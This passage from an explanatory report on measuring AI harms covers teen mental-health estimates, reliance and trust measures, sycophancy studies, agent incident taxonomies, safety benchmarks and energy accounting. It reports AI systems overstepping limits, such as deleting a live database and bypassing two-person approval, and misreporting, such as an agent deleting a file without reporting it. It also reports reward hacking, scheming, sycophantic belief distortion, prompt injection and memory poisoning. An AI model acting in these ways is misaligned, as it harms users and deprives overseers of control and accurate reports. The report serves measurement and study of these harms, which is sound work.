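The review also tests models from 2026 on conversations with US teenagers about mental health. The researchers used a clinical scale with four levels of severity, which experts converted to weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. They combined these weights with the quality of the answers, the prevalence of each problem and estimates of how many teenagers use each chatbot. For suicide attempts that led to injury, the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.

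The OpenAI model's total burden was 14 times that of Anthropic's model because the estimates assume that OpenAI's chatbot has about 20 times as many of these conversations, 46,200 a month against 2,300. Both models gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time, and the OpenAI model had the lower burden per conversation, about 0.34 against 0.52. A health authority deciding which company to contact first would want the total burden, but a school choosing a chatbot would want the burden per conversation.

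These are estimates of possible exposure, not observations of harm to teenagers. A language model graded the answers, and it agreed exactly with an expert on 77% of a sample of 30. The weights also reflect a judgement that one conversation at the highest level matters as much as ten at the second level. The researchers published the weights, so anyone who disagrees can change them and recalculate.

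For many harms, nobody has good figures to put into such a calculation. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that the use of AI for scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate images is well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe these harms are remain limited. A developer can measure a model's refusal rate in an afternoon, but measuring the prevalence and severity of a harm may take years of work with police forces, hospitals and victims.

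### Thresholds in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will require some developers to set thresholds. Article 9 covers risk management for high-risk AI systems. Leaseurope, the leasing industry's federation, notes that these include systems for assessing people's creditworthiness. If the bank operated in the EU and had built its own scoring model, it would have to comply with Article 9.

Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 9*, developers must test a high-risk system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds that are appropriate to the intended purpose" before putting it on the market or into service. They must also reduce the risk until the remaining risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, is judged acceptable.

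Setting thresholds in advance prevents organizations from adjusting them to fit their results. For example, a bank that had already seen its ratio of 0.70 might be tempted to decide that 0.65 was good enough. Requiring each hazard to be considered separately also makes it harder to hide a serious problem behind a good average.

Article 9 does not specify which metrics to use, how high the thresholds should be or who decides that a remaining risk is acceptable. Some of this is sensible, since one threshold could hardly suit both a credit model and a medical device. But a bank could comply on paper by choosing an easy metric and a lenient threshold, and a regulator would then have to argue that these choices were not "appropriate".

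Technical standards are supposed to fill in some of the detail, and developers who follow the official ones will be presumed to comply with the corresponding requirements. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

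The delay is one reason the EU postponed the rules. Article 9 was due to apply to credit models from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postpones it to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for those that are high-risk because they are part of regulated products. Systems in use before those dates will generally be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that launches its model in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design could therefore avoid Article 9 for years.

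The word "probabilistic" could affect whether a model passes. After the bank retrained its model, the ratio rose to 0.85, which passes the 80% rule. But the 95% interval for that month runs from about 0.73 to just under 1, so the true ratio could easily be below 0.80. A probabilistic threshold might require the whole interval to be above 0.80. To meet that requirement with the same approval rates, the bank would need to test the model on about 4,200 applications, or seven months' worth.

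## Measures of how people use and respond to a system

Loan officers decide what happens to the assistant's outputs, so the bank also has to measure how the officers respond to them. It can use behavioural measures, such as how often officers follow a recommendation, or self-reported ones, such as their ratings of how much they trust the assistant. In the collection by Rismani and colleagues, 137 of the 791 measures (17.3%) are self-reported. Among measures of interpersonal harm, self-reports outnumber behavioural measures by about three to one.

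### How far advice moves a decision

The simplest behavioural measure is the acceptance rate, the share of cases in which people follow the system's advice. A high rate may reflect agreement rather than influence, because people would sometimes have made the same decision without the advice. To separate the two, researchers often ask people to decide alone first, then show them the advice and let them change their minds.

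The switch fraction is the share of disagreements in which the person changes to the system's answer. Suppose an officer at first disagrees with the model on 30 of 100 applications and switches on 18 of them. Her switch fraction is 60%, although she ends up agreeing with the model on 88 of the 100.

For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice. Suppose the officer first gives the nurse a 60% chance of repaying, the model's estimate is 40%, and the officer then settles on 45%:

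weight of advice = (45 − 60) ÷ (40 − 60) = 0.75

A score of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and 1 means that she adopted it completely.

Advice can also change the standard someone applies. An officer working alone might approve anyone she thinks has at least a 70% chance of repaying. With the model's recommendations, she might require 80%. Her decision threshold would have risen by ten percentage points, and she would reject applicants whose chance she puts between 70% and 80%, whom she would have approved on her own.

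A large effect can mean that an officer relies too much on the system, but it can also mean that the officer is making better decisions by moving towards good advice. Researchers can't use any of these measures to tell good influence from bad unless they also know which advice was right.

### Accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. To measure both, the bank could give its officers 100 past loans without telling them which borrowers repaid. Suppose the model's recommendation is right for 80 of the loans and wrong for 20, and three officers make these decisions:

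| | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 72 of 80 | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 14 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Acceptance rate | 86% | 86% | 100% |
| Over-reliance | 70% | 35% | 100% |
| Under-reliance | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| Right final decisions | 78 | 92 | 80 |

Ana and Ben have the same acceptance rate, but Ben makes 14 more right decisions because he is much better at spotting bad advice. Carla accepts all the model's advice and still does slightly better than Ana. But her accuracy depends entirely on the model's, and both would fall if the bank began lending to a different kind of customer. Final accuracy therefore can't replace the two reliance rates.

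The rates also depend on how researchers treat the officer's first decision. Suppose Ana had already made the same mistake on ten of the 20 loans before she saw the wrong recommendations. She had been right about the other ten, but the advice changed her mind on four of them. Her over-reliance is 14 out of 20 (70%) if every wrong acceptance counts, but 4 out of 10 (40%) if researchers look only at the loans she first got right. The 70% is a better guide to how many bad recommendations she accepts, and the 40% to how much harm the advice adds.

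Researchers have not settled on one definition of appropriate reliance, which requires people to tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments with objective measures of it and found three views of the concept, two of which appeared in ten studies each. Explanations and other interventions improved appropriate reliance in seven studies, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six. Because the definitions vary, it is hard to know how much of the disagreement in these results comes from the interventions themselves.

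The participants were novices in 20 of the 22 studies, so the results may not apply to experienced loan officers. Twenty studies also used a multi-step procedure, such as asking for a decision before and after the advice. This makes the advice's influence easier to measure, but an officer who must decide first may think harder than one who sees the recommendation immediately.

The bank's recommendations are easier to mark as right or wrong than a chatbot's answers, because a loan is either repaid or not. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that language models can produce answers that are partly correct or a matter of opinion. If the assistant gives four sound reasons for a refusal and one invented one, an officer who accepts the explanation is right to rely on the four and wrong to rely on the fifth. Advice about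 whether to leave a partner may have no correct answer to compare it with.

### Trust, control and fairness scales

Self-reported measures include scales for trust, like the one for the bank's assistant, and for perceived control and perceived fairness. Perceived control is how much influence people feel they have over the result, and perceived fairness is how fair a decision, or the process behind it, seemed to them.

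These scores are hard to tie to a hazard because the same score can be good or bad, depending on how accurate the system is. Suppose officers give the assistant an average trust rating of 6 out of 7. That is reasonable if its explanations are right 98% of the time, but dangerous if they are right 60% of the time. Even if overall accuracy is good, the rating may be too high for some applicants. If the explanations are right 95% of the time for applicants with long credit histories but only 60% for those with short ones, a rating of 6 is too high for applicants with short histories, such as the nurse, who need the officer to be sceptical.

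Trust also predicts behaviour only loosely. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people may rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. An officer with 60 files to clear by Friday may follow recommendations she doesn't trust. Fairness ratings have a similar problem. A courteous explanation could make a bad refusal seem fair, and someone the bank was right to refuse may still feel cheated.

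In experiments on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them, trust and harm increased together. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people talked to either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model about personal conflicts. Those who used the sycophantic model became less willing to repair the conflict. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more likely to say they would use it again. In an exploratory analysis, the sycophantic model's answers mentioned the other person in the conflict and their point of view less often.

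A developer who measured only trust or satisfaction would have chosen the more harmful model. But willingness to repair a conflict is also self-reported, so the experiment is a reason to choose self-report questions carefully, not to abandon them. The experiment measured intentions, and some participants may have behaved better or worse than they said they would. It also did not survey the people on the other side of the conflicts, who might never get an apology.

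Rismani and colleagues argue that developers should not optimise a system for people's perceptions, but could miss harm that users experience if they ignore those perceptions. Loneliness and humiliation are partly feelings, and the most direct way to learn about them is to ask people. Self-reports can also explain behaviour. Officers at two branches of the bank might accept 92% of the model's refusals, at one branch because they agree with the model and at the other because managers reprimand anyone who overrules it. A perceived control scale could reveal the difference. Trust scores are most useful alongside the system's accuracy and a record of what people did.

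### Testing conversations instead of single answers

Most safety tests of chatbots examine one answer at a time. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* criticizes this approach for ignoring how a conversation develops, treating all users as alike, and measuring what a model produces instead of how people change.

Some harmful patterns consist of answers that are each harmless. One accurate explanation that makes a refusal sound final is no cause for concern, but an officer who reads 40 such explanations in a week may stop checking. Other patterns appear only after several turns. For example, models become more likely to express feelings or claim a relationship with the user as a conversation goes on. A model may also respond differently to some users, such as someone who mentions a recent bereavement.

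The third fault is the hardest to correct. A classifier can identify manipulative language in a transcript, but researchers have to measure people to find out whether the language changed their decisions. They could use a psychological scale, such as one for decision regret, or record what people do afterwards, such as whether they donate money on the system's advice.

An evaluator can study longer interactions by simulating users, running experiments or analysing records of real conversations. A simulated user is usually another language model playing the part of a person.

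| | Simulated users | Experiments with people | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low once someone has built and checked the simulation | High, especially over weeks or months | Low per conversation for the company that holds them |
| Realism | Lowest; simulations can flatten marginalised groups into stereotypes | Limited by artificial tasks and settings | Highest |
| Privacy | Little risk if the simulation uses no personal data | Participants can consent | Serious risk, and outsiders seldom get access |
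| Evidence of an effect on people | None without a separate human study | Strong if researchers assign conditions at random | Mostly correlations |

Simulated users are most useful for conversations that would be unethical to stage with real people, such as those involving a teenager in crisis. They can show how a model behaves over 50 turns, but not how the conversation would affect a real person, such as by making them lonelier. The three methods work best together. Once an experiment has linked a pattern in a model's answers to a change in people, evaluators can look for that pattern with an inexpensive automated test.

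This approach still misses slow effects unless somebody repeats the measurements. Only a few of the papers Rismani and colleagues collected, all on environmental harm, discussed how their measures could support long-term monitoring.

### Four weeks with a chatbot

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the larger experiments on repeated use. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Participants completed scales for loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with bad consequences.

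People who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent and less sociable at the end of the trial, after adjustment for their starting scores. The coefficient for daily use was 0.10 for emotional dependence (on a scale from 1 to 5) and 0.03 for loneliness (on a scale from 1 to 4). The researchers did not assign the amount of use, so people who were becoming lonelier for other reasons may have turned to the chatbot more.

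The random assignment gives better evidence about the type of chatbot, but adjusting for daily use complicates this comparison too. After the adjustment, people with the engaging voice scored 0.11 lower on emotional dependence than people with text. They also used the chatbot for longer, an average of 6.16 minutes a day compared with 4.35 for text users. If an engaging voice makes people talk longer, and talking longer makes them more dependent, the adjusted result leaves out part of the harm the voice causes. A developer deciding whether to offer the voice would also want the unadjusted comparison.

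With the same adjustment, people assigned personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier than those assigned open-ended ones, but less dependent on the chatbot. An evaluator using only one of the two scales, loneliness or dependence, would have judged personal conversations worse or better depending on which scale they used.

Participants who trusted the chatbot more were also more emotionally dependent on it, with a coefficient of 0.13. Fang and colleagues measured trust only at the end, so either could have led to the other. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one for a month is better or worse than not using one. It tested GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced, so its methods will probably stay useful longer than its coefficients.

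### Disempowerment in real conversations

Anthropic has access to conversations with its chatbot Claude that outside researchers can't see. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million of them from one week in December 2025, looking for signs that Claude might disempower users by distorting their beliefs, replacing their moral judgements or taking over personal decisions. In some conversations, Claude confirmed a user's belief that relatives and intelligence agencies were spying on them. In others, it wrote romantic messages that users apparently sent word for word.

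To protect privacy, the researchers used language models, rather than human readers, to classify the conversations. A small model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The researchers worked from these ratings and from summaries of groups of similar conversations.

They distinguish the potential for disempowerment from actual disempowerment, much as safety engineers distinguish a hazard from a harm. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations would have 76,000 such conversations a day. Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of actions that did not reflect the user's own values appeared in 0.018%. Some users wrote that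 they regretted sending a message Claude had drafted, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

Rates vary widely by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of disempowerment. The figure was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use. If programmers used Claude more, the overall rate would fall even if nothing improved for people asking about relationships.

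Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual disempowerment are likely a lower bound, because many people never return to a conversation to report what happened. That is plausible, but rating errors could also make the figures too high, and even a few false positives matter when cases are this rare. If the classifier wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076%.

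The published check can't rule this out. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a person's, but a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". The classifiers also flagged some conversations for users treating Claude as a master when the users had actually made Claude call them "Master". The researchers warn against treating their results as precise estimates.

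In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was below average when users had apparently acted against their own values, but above average when they had adopted a distorted belief. This fits the sycophancy experiments. Users can report harms they recognise, but those who have come to believe a conspiracy theory may be grateful that the chatbot confirmed it.

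### When agents act for people

An AI agent can take actions for its user, such as buying goods or deleting files, so the user may not see a mistake until it has taken effect. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 incidents by what went wrong between agents and people.

The team copied the AIAAIC Repository and the AI Incident Database in June 2026, searched their 3,754 records for incidents involving agents, and checked each candidate against its sources. Two researchers drafted categories from 200 incidents and revised them over more than 16 rounds. They then independently coded 139 incidents, and their agreement on the failure modes had a kappa between 0.74 and 0.93. They also coded autonomy as low if a person was involved in each of the agent's contributions, as with ordinary chatbots, and high if the agent acted on its own between checks.

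| Stage | What went wrong | Incidents | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the interaction | People did not know they were dealing with an AI, or what its role was | 88 | 28% |
| | They could not tell where information came from | 224 | 18% |
| | They could not see what the agent was doing | 38 | 50% |
| | They could not easily pause, redirect or limit it | 81 | 44% |
| | The agent went beyond the request | 261 | 35% |
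| After an error | Nobody noticed the error in time | 152 | 25% |
| | People saw the problem but had no time to stop it | 60 | 90% |
| | An attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person failed | 42 | 40% |
| | People could not undo or repair the damage | 42 | 48% |
| Over time | The agent's behaviour drifted | 56 | 23% |
| | It used permissions beyond their original purpose | 44 | 64% |
| | People became unhealthily dependent on it | 54 | 9% |

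The counts add up to more than 695 because one incident can have several failure modes. They also describe publicised failures, so they don't show how common each problem is in use. The researchers checked 280 of the 2,775 records that their search had not picked out and found 23 that belonged in the collection. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents, or about a quarter of all relevant incidents. All 23 fitted the existing categories, but a sample that small could easily miss a rare new type.

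Wang and colleagues argue that what users were told, and whether they could stop or undo an action, depend on the deployment as well as the model. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. If the agent had only been able to report prices, the same misunderstanding would have produced a list instead of a purchase. Another user watched an agent delete her emails and could not stop it from her phone. By the time she reached her computer, it had permanently deleted more than 200.

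The same would be true at the bank. Suppose the assistant misreads the nurse's income and drafts a refusal letter. If an officer has to send the letter, she may notice the error and delete the draft. If the assistant sends letters automatically, the nurse may have given up the flat before anyone checks the letter. A test of the model alone would give the same score in both cases.

This argument is a convincing account of how such failures happen, but the incidents don't test it directly. Each happened under one set of arrangements, and nobody repeated it with the same model under a different set. The high-autonomy cases are also mostly more recent, so differences between the two groups may partly reflect newer products. Some of the pattern also follows from the definitions, because an agent that acts between checks leaves people less time to intervene.

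Approval steps can fail. Amazon's Kiro coding agent inherited an engineer's access rights, bypassed a rule requiring two people to approve changes, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Officers who approve hundreds of letters may also stop reading them.

Wang and colleagues propose tests that keep the model and the task fixed and vary the deployment. They expect the tests to produce a description of what people can see, stop and undo, rather than a score for the agent. Parts of that description could still be numerical. For example, the bank could insert errors into test letters and measure how many errors the officers catch, how long they have before a letter goes out, and how often attempts to stop a letter succeed.

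## Measures of whole systems, agents and effects on society

Most of the full-system measures that Rismani and colleagues collected are about sustainability, such as a system's total energy use, which a meter can record. Evaluators rely on benchmarks, incident records and even companies' reports to investors for questions a meter can't answer, such as what an AI agent might do with a bank's email account or how automated lending affects a town.

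### Energy and carbon

The basic calculation has two steps:

energy = power × time × data-centre overhead

emissions = energy × carbon intensity of the grid

Suppose the bank runs its assistant on its own server, which draws 2 kilowatts for the 6 hours a day it is working and 0.5 kilowatts for the 18 hours it is waiting. Cooling and other overhead add 20%:

(2 × 6 + 0.5 × 18) × 1.2 = 25.2 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a day

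If the local grid emits 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kWh, the assistant causes about 10 kilograms of emissions a day, compared with 1.3 kilograms at 50 grams per kWh. *Toward Sustainable Generative AI* (2025) notes that some measurement tools report only energy, so users have to multiply by the regional carbon intensity themselves.

The result depends heavily on what the bank includes. If it metered only the working hours and ignored overhead, it would report 12 kWh, less than half the full amount. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, found a similar gap for Google's Gemini assistant. The median text prompt used 0.10 watt-hours (Wh) when they counted mostly the active AI chips, and 0.24 Wh when they added the host computers' processors and memory, idle machines and data-centre overhead. The larger figure still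 excludes training, users' devices and the networks outside Google's data centres.

Laboratory tests can instead overestimate the energy each prompt needs, because some benchmarks process one prompt at a time, while a company with many users can process their prompts together. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) treats energy per query as a joint result of the model, the software that serves it and the hardware. For example, if officers send the bank's server 4,200 requests a day, each uses 6 Wh on average. If they send twice as many to the same model and the server works for 12 hours, each uses about 4.3 Wh, because the server spends less time waiting.

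A median is also a poor basis for estimating a total. Suppose nine in ten of the officers' requests use 0.2 Wh each, and the tenth, a review of a complete file, uses 5 Wh. The median is 0.2 Wh but the mean is 0.68 Wh, so multiplying the median by the number of requests would leave out about 70% of the electricity used.

Energy use per prompt can fall while total energy use rises. Elsworth and colleagues report that energy per median prompt fell 33-fold in a year. Emissions per median prompt fell 44-fold, partly because their method counts the clean electricity that Google buys. Yet the International Energy Agency expects data centres' electricity use to rise from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030, according to *Accounting for AI Inference in Corporate GHG Inventories* (2026). Engineers need the figure per prompt to compare two versions of a model, but the effect on the climate depends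 on total emissions.

Some measures in the Rismani collection add up the energy used in several stages of development. This gives a fair total of the energy already used, but it doesn't model how one stage affects another, so the bank couldn't use it to predict the effect of a change.

For example, the bank might try to save energy by shortening the prompts it sends to the assistant. *The Compression Paradox in LLM Inference* (2026) models each output token as using three to five times as much energy as an input token. At a ratio of four, a request with 1,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens uses 1,000 + 4 × 300 = 2,200 units of energy. If the bank halves the prompt and the assistant, now missing some context, writes 500 tokens instead of 300, the request uses 500 + 4 × 500 = 2,500 units, or 14% more. The paper finds that the real effect of compressing prompts depends on which provider's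 model receives them.

### Why agents strain the five components

The five components suit a system that takes an input and produces an output. An agent does this repeatedly, and its output at one step can become its input at the next.

Suppose the bank lets its assistant search files, send letters and keep notes between sessions. On Monday it writes a note that self-employed applicants tend to overstate their income. On Tuesday it reads the note and questions a plumber's accurate statement of income. The note was an output that later became an input, and a tester who read only the letters would miss it. Only the full-system component covers whether the assistant may send a letter without approval, because that permission is not a property of its data, model or outputs.

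Research on agents suggests that their tools and memory both affect safety. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of scheming, in which agents deceptively pursue goals of their own. Removing a single tool cut the rate of scheming from 59% to 3%. In a test of memory, attackers succeeded more than 80% of the time after corrupting less than 0.1% of what the agent had stored. Memory can also fail without an attacker, because software summarises an agent's working text when it grows too long, and the summary may omit an instruction such as "confirm before acting".

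The software around a model can also change the result. On one set of tests, attacks succeeded 62.5% of the time against single agents and 83.7% of the time against teams of agents with a central coordinator. In another benchmark, checking only the final outputs missed 41.7% of privacy violations, because agents had leaked the information elsewhere, such as in messages to one another. A good score for a model or its outputs is therefore weak evidence that an agent built from it is safe.

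### Forty benchmarks and four rankings

Li and colleagues catalogued 40 benchmarks for agent safety, published between April 2023 and March 2026. Of these, 34 run in a sandbox, an isolated environment with simulated or restricted tools, and only one uses live systems. Most (24) record unsafe behaviour without recording whether the agent can do its job. An agent can look safe on such a test because it is too incompetent to carry out an attacker's instructions, and it may become dangerous if its developer makes it more capable.

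Li and colleagues compared 12 models on four benchmarks to find out whether the benchmarks agree. AgentHarm tests whether agents carry out harmful requests. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test whether agents obey instructions that an attacker has hidden in the material they work with. ODCV-Bench tests whether agents break rules to meet a performance target. The table shows the scores of five of the models, where a higher score means the model is less safe.

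| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Not completed | 92% | 42% | 16% |

Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. A company choosing a model could reach opposite conclusions about Grok 4.20's safety depending on which benchmark it consulted.

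Li and colleagues summarised the agreement with Kendall's W. To calculate it, they rank the models on each benchmark and add up each model's ranks. If the benchmarks agree, some models have very low totals and others very high ones. If they disagree, the totals bunch together. With m benchmarks, n models and S as the sum of the squared differences between each total and the average total:

W = 12S ÷ (m² × (n³ − n))

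W is 1 if every benchmark gives the same ranking and 0 if every model's ranks add up to the same total. Random rankings on four benchmarks give an average W of 0.25. Li and colleagues found a W of 0.10 with a p-value of 0.94, which means that random rankings would agree at least this well 94% of the time.

This result fails to show that the benchmarks agree, which is weaker than showing that they disagree. Only 11 models had complete results on the four benchmarks, so W would have to reach about 0.46 to be statistically significant, and the test could easily miss moderate agreement. InjecAgent also did almost nothing to separate the models, because ten of the 11 scored zero. The other 36 benchmarks might agree better, especially those that test the same risk. Some disagreement is also reasonable, since refusing a criminal's request and ignoring a hidden instruction are different skills.

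The AgentDojo results need checking before anyone relies on them. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro followed every hidden instruction in AgentDojo but none of the 50 in InjecAgent. Li and colleagues explain the AgentDojo result by saying that highly capable agents follow all instructions, including an attacker's, but this does not explain the InjecAgent result. Accidentally reversing the AgentDojo scores would produce the same pattern.

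The finding that benchmarks disagree depends largely on the AgentDojo column, whose scores may be reversed. Recalculating W from the published scores, with tied models sharing a rank, gives 0.19. The difference from 0.10 probably comes from how each calculation treats ties. Reversing the AgentDojo scores raises W to 0.56, which random rankings would reach less than 2% of the time. Readers can't tell from the published table whether a reversal happened.

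### Cheating on ordinary tasks

AgentDojo and InjecAgent both measure harm that requires an attacker, but agents can also cause damage while doing ordinary work. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a benchmark for reward hacking, or cheating to complete a task. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

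*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports scores from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

The average doesn't show how the cheating is distributed across scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%. An agent would get that score whether it cheated in every run of two scenarios and never in the other 23, or in 8% of the runs of every scenario. The bank could keep the first kind of agent away from two kinds of task, but it would have to supervise the second on every task. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, which also makes the benchmark harder for outsiders to check.

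Testers can also miss cheating. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, used a language model to read all of an agent's reasoning and actions and label any cheating. The institute treats its results as lower bounds because the model may miss some cheating.

### Incident records as a measure of harm

Incident records are closer to harm than any benchmark because they describe events outside a test. Using them as a measure means deciding what counts as one incident. The definitions of an incident from the OECD and of a "serious incident" in the EU AI Act mainly require harm to have occurred. The AI Incident Database also accepts near harm. California's SB 53 covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe, even if nobody has been hurt.

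Sidhu and colleagues list how to count repeated and widespread harm as an open problem. If the bank's model wrongly refuses 30 people in a year, a database might record one incident, 30 or none, depending on its rules.

Many harms never reach a database. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. People can only report harms they notice. The nurse who lost her flat has no way to know that the assistant's explanation misled the officer, so she cannot report it. Databases that depend on the media also over-represent incidents that involve large companies or appear in English-language news.

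The records also do not include how often people use each system without trouble. Ten incidents in a million tasks is a much lower rate than five in a thousand, but a database would list only the incidents, not the number of tasks. A rise in recorded incidents could mean that systems are getting worse, that more people are using them or that journalists are paying more attention.

### Realised harm and demonstrated capability

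Many records of agent failures describe researchers' demonstrations of what could go wrong. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) separates these demonstrations from realised harm, in which a real party suffered a consequence. The registry codes a July 2025 incident as realised because a coding agent on the platform Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database after repeated instructions not to make changes. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. The registry codes that case as demonstrated because no customer is known to have lost data that way.

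The registry has 487 records. Kumar and colleagues sort them by how the event became public:

| How the event became public | Records | Realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| An attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| A failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| A researcher or company disclosed a weakness | 199 | 2 |
| A research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent itself acted, 81 (24%) involved realised harm. This share depends on which records are included, so it does not mean that 24% of agent failures hurt someone. If researchers published another 200 demonstrations that caused no harm, the share would fall to 15% although no agent had become safer. Leaving out the largest source of records, a website about security research, raises it to 31%.

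The same problem affects comparisons within the registry. Realised harm appears in 8% of the records for simple assistants and 54% of those for fully autonomous agents. However, most records about assistants are disclosures of weaknesses, while more than half of those about autonomous agents are real attacks or failures. Kumar and colleagues warn against treating the difference in realised harm as an effect of autonomy.

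The registry is more useful for finding gaps in tests. All 1,054 standard cases in InjecAgent involve an attacker, so a developer who used only that benchmark would not test for failures like the 92 in the registry that involved no attacker. The registry's makers work for a company that sells security products for agents, so they have an interest in which failures they collect and how they code them. A second reviewer checked every label but could see the first coder's choices, so the registry has no measure of how often two coders would agree independently.

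*Documented AI Agent Incidents* uses a narrower definition. It lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions, and scores each for overreach and deception. Twenty-five cases involved both. The list can help evaluators study deliberate misbehaviour, but it would exclude cases where an agent harmed someone through an honest misunderstanding.

### What companies tell investors

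Company filings are another possible record of harm to society. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. In theory, harm to the public should eventually appear in these filings, because it can lead to fines, lawsuits or lost customers.

Allmendinger and colleagues tested this by matching incidents to the filings of the companies involved. The filings covered the type of risk involved in 67% of system failures, such as false information and security weaknesses, but in only 2% of social system harms (4 of 169). In one of the cases not covered, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Alphabet, Google's parent company, did not disclose that type of risk before the incident or in its next filing.

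Differences in which companies had which incidents do not fully explain the gap. Allmendinger and colleagues randomly shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents in the same year. On average, companies would have disclosed 54% of system failures and 29% of social system harms in advance under this shuffling. The real figures were 62% and 1%. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft each showed the same pattern.

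Company filings continued to miss almost all social system harms even as companies wrote more about AI. The share they missed fell from 99% before 2024 to 96% afterwards, while the share of representational harms they missed fell from 85% to 3%.

Allmendinger and colleagues think this is because it is hard to make a company pay for harm that falls on everyone. The bank example fits this explanation. If the bank unfairly refused applicants from group B, they could sue, and its lawyers would probably want to warn investors. If ten banks bought the same model and a district slowly lost access to credit, perhaps no resident would have a strong claim against any of them. But the study measured disclosure, not financial risk, so it can't show whether these harms cost companies little or whether companies left out costs they should have disclosed.

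The 2% also covers a narrower group of harms than the name suggests. It includes damage to public information, disinformation and surveillance, and the concentration of power, but not environmental damage or lost jobs. The study also excludes companies that do not file with the commission, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Even the 67% is generous as a measure of harm, because a general warning about a type of risk counted as a match. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

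### Harms that build up slowly

Incident records can miss slow harms, such as a district's gradual loss of credit. The AIAAIC Repository, for example, defines an incident as a "sudden" event that becomes public.

A single measurement has a similar weakness, and so does a series in which each measurement is compared only with the one before. Suppose the bank approves 60% of applications from one district when it launches its model, and the rate then falls by one percentage point each quarter. With 600 applications a quarter, the 95% margin of error is about four points either way, so the bank ignores any change of less than five. If it compares each quarter only with the previous one, it will probably never notice a problem, even though the approval rate will be down to 48% after three years. Comparing each quarter with the launch should reveal the fall after a little over a year.

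The bank would still have to find out why approvals fell. A local factory might have closed, which would make people less able to repay under any lending system. Comparing the district with similar places where lenders did not use the model would help. Data from the other banks would also help, since each bank can see only its own refusals, but a regulator would probably have to collect it.

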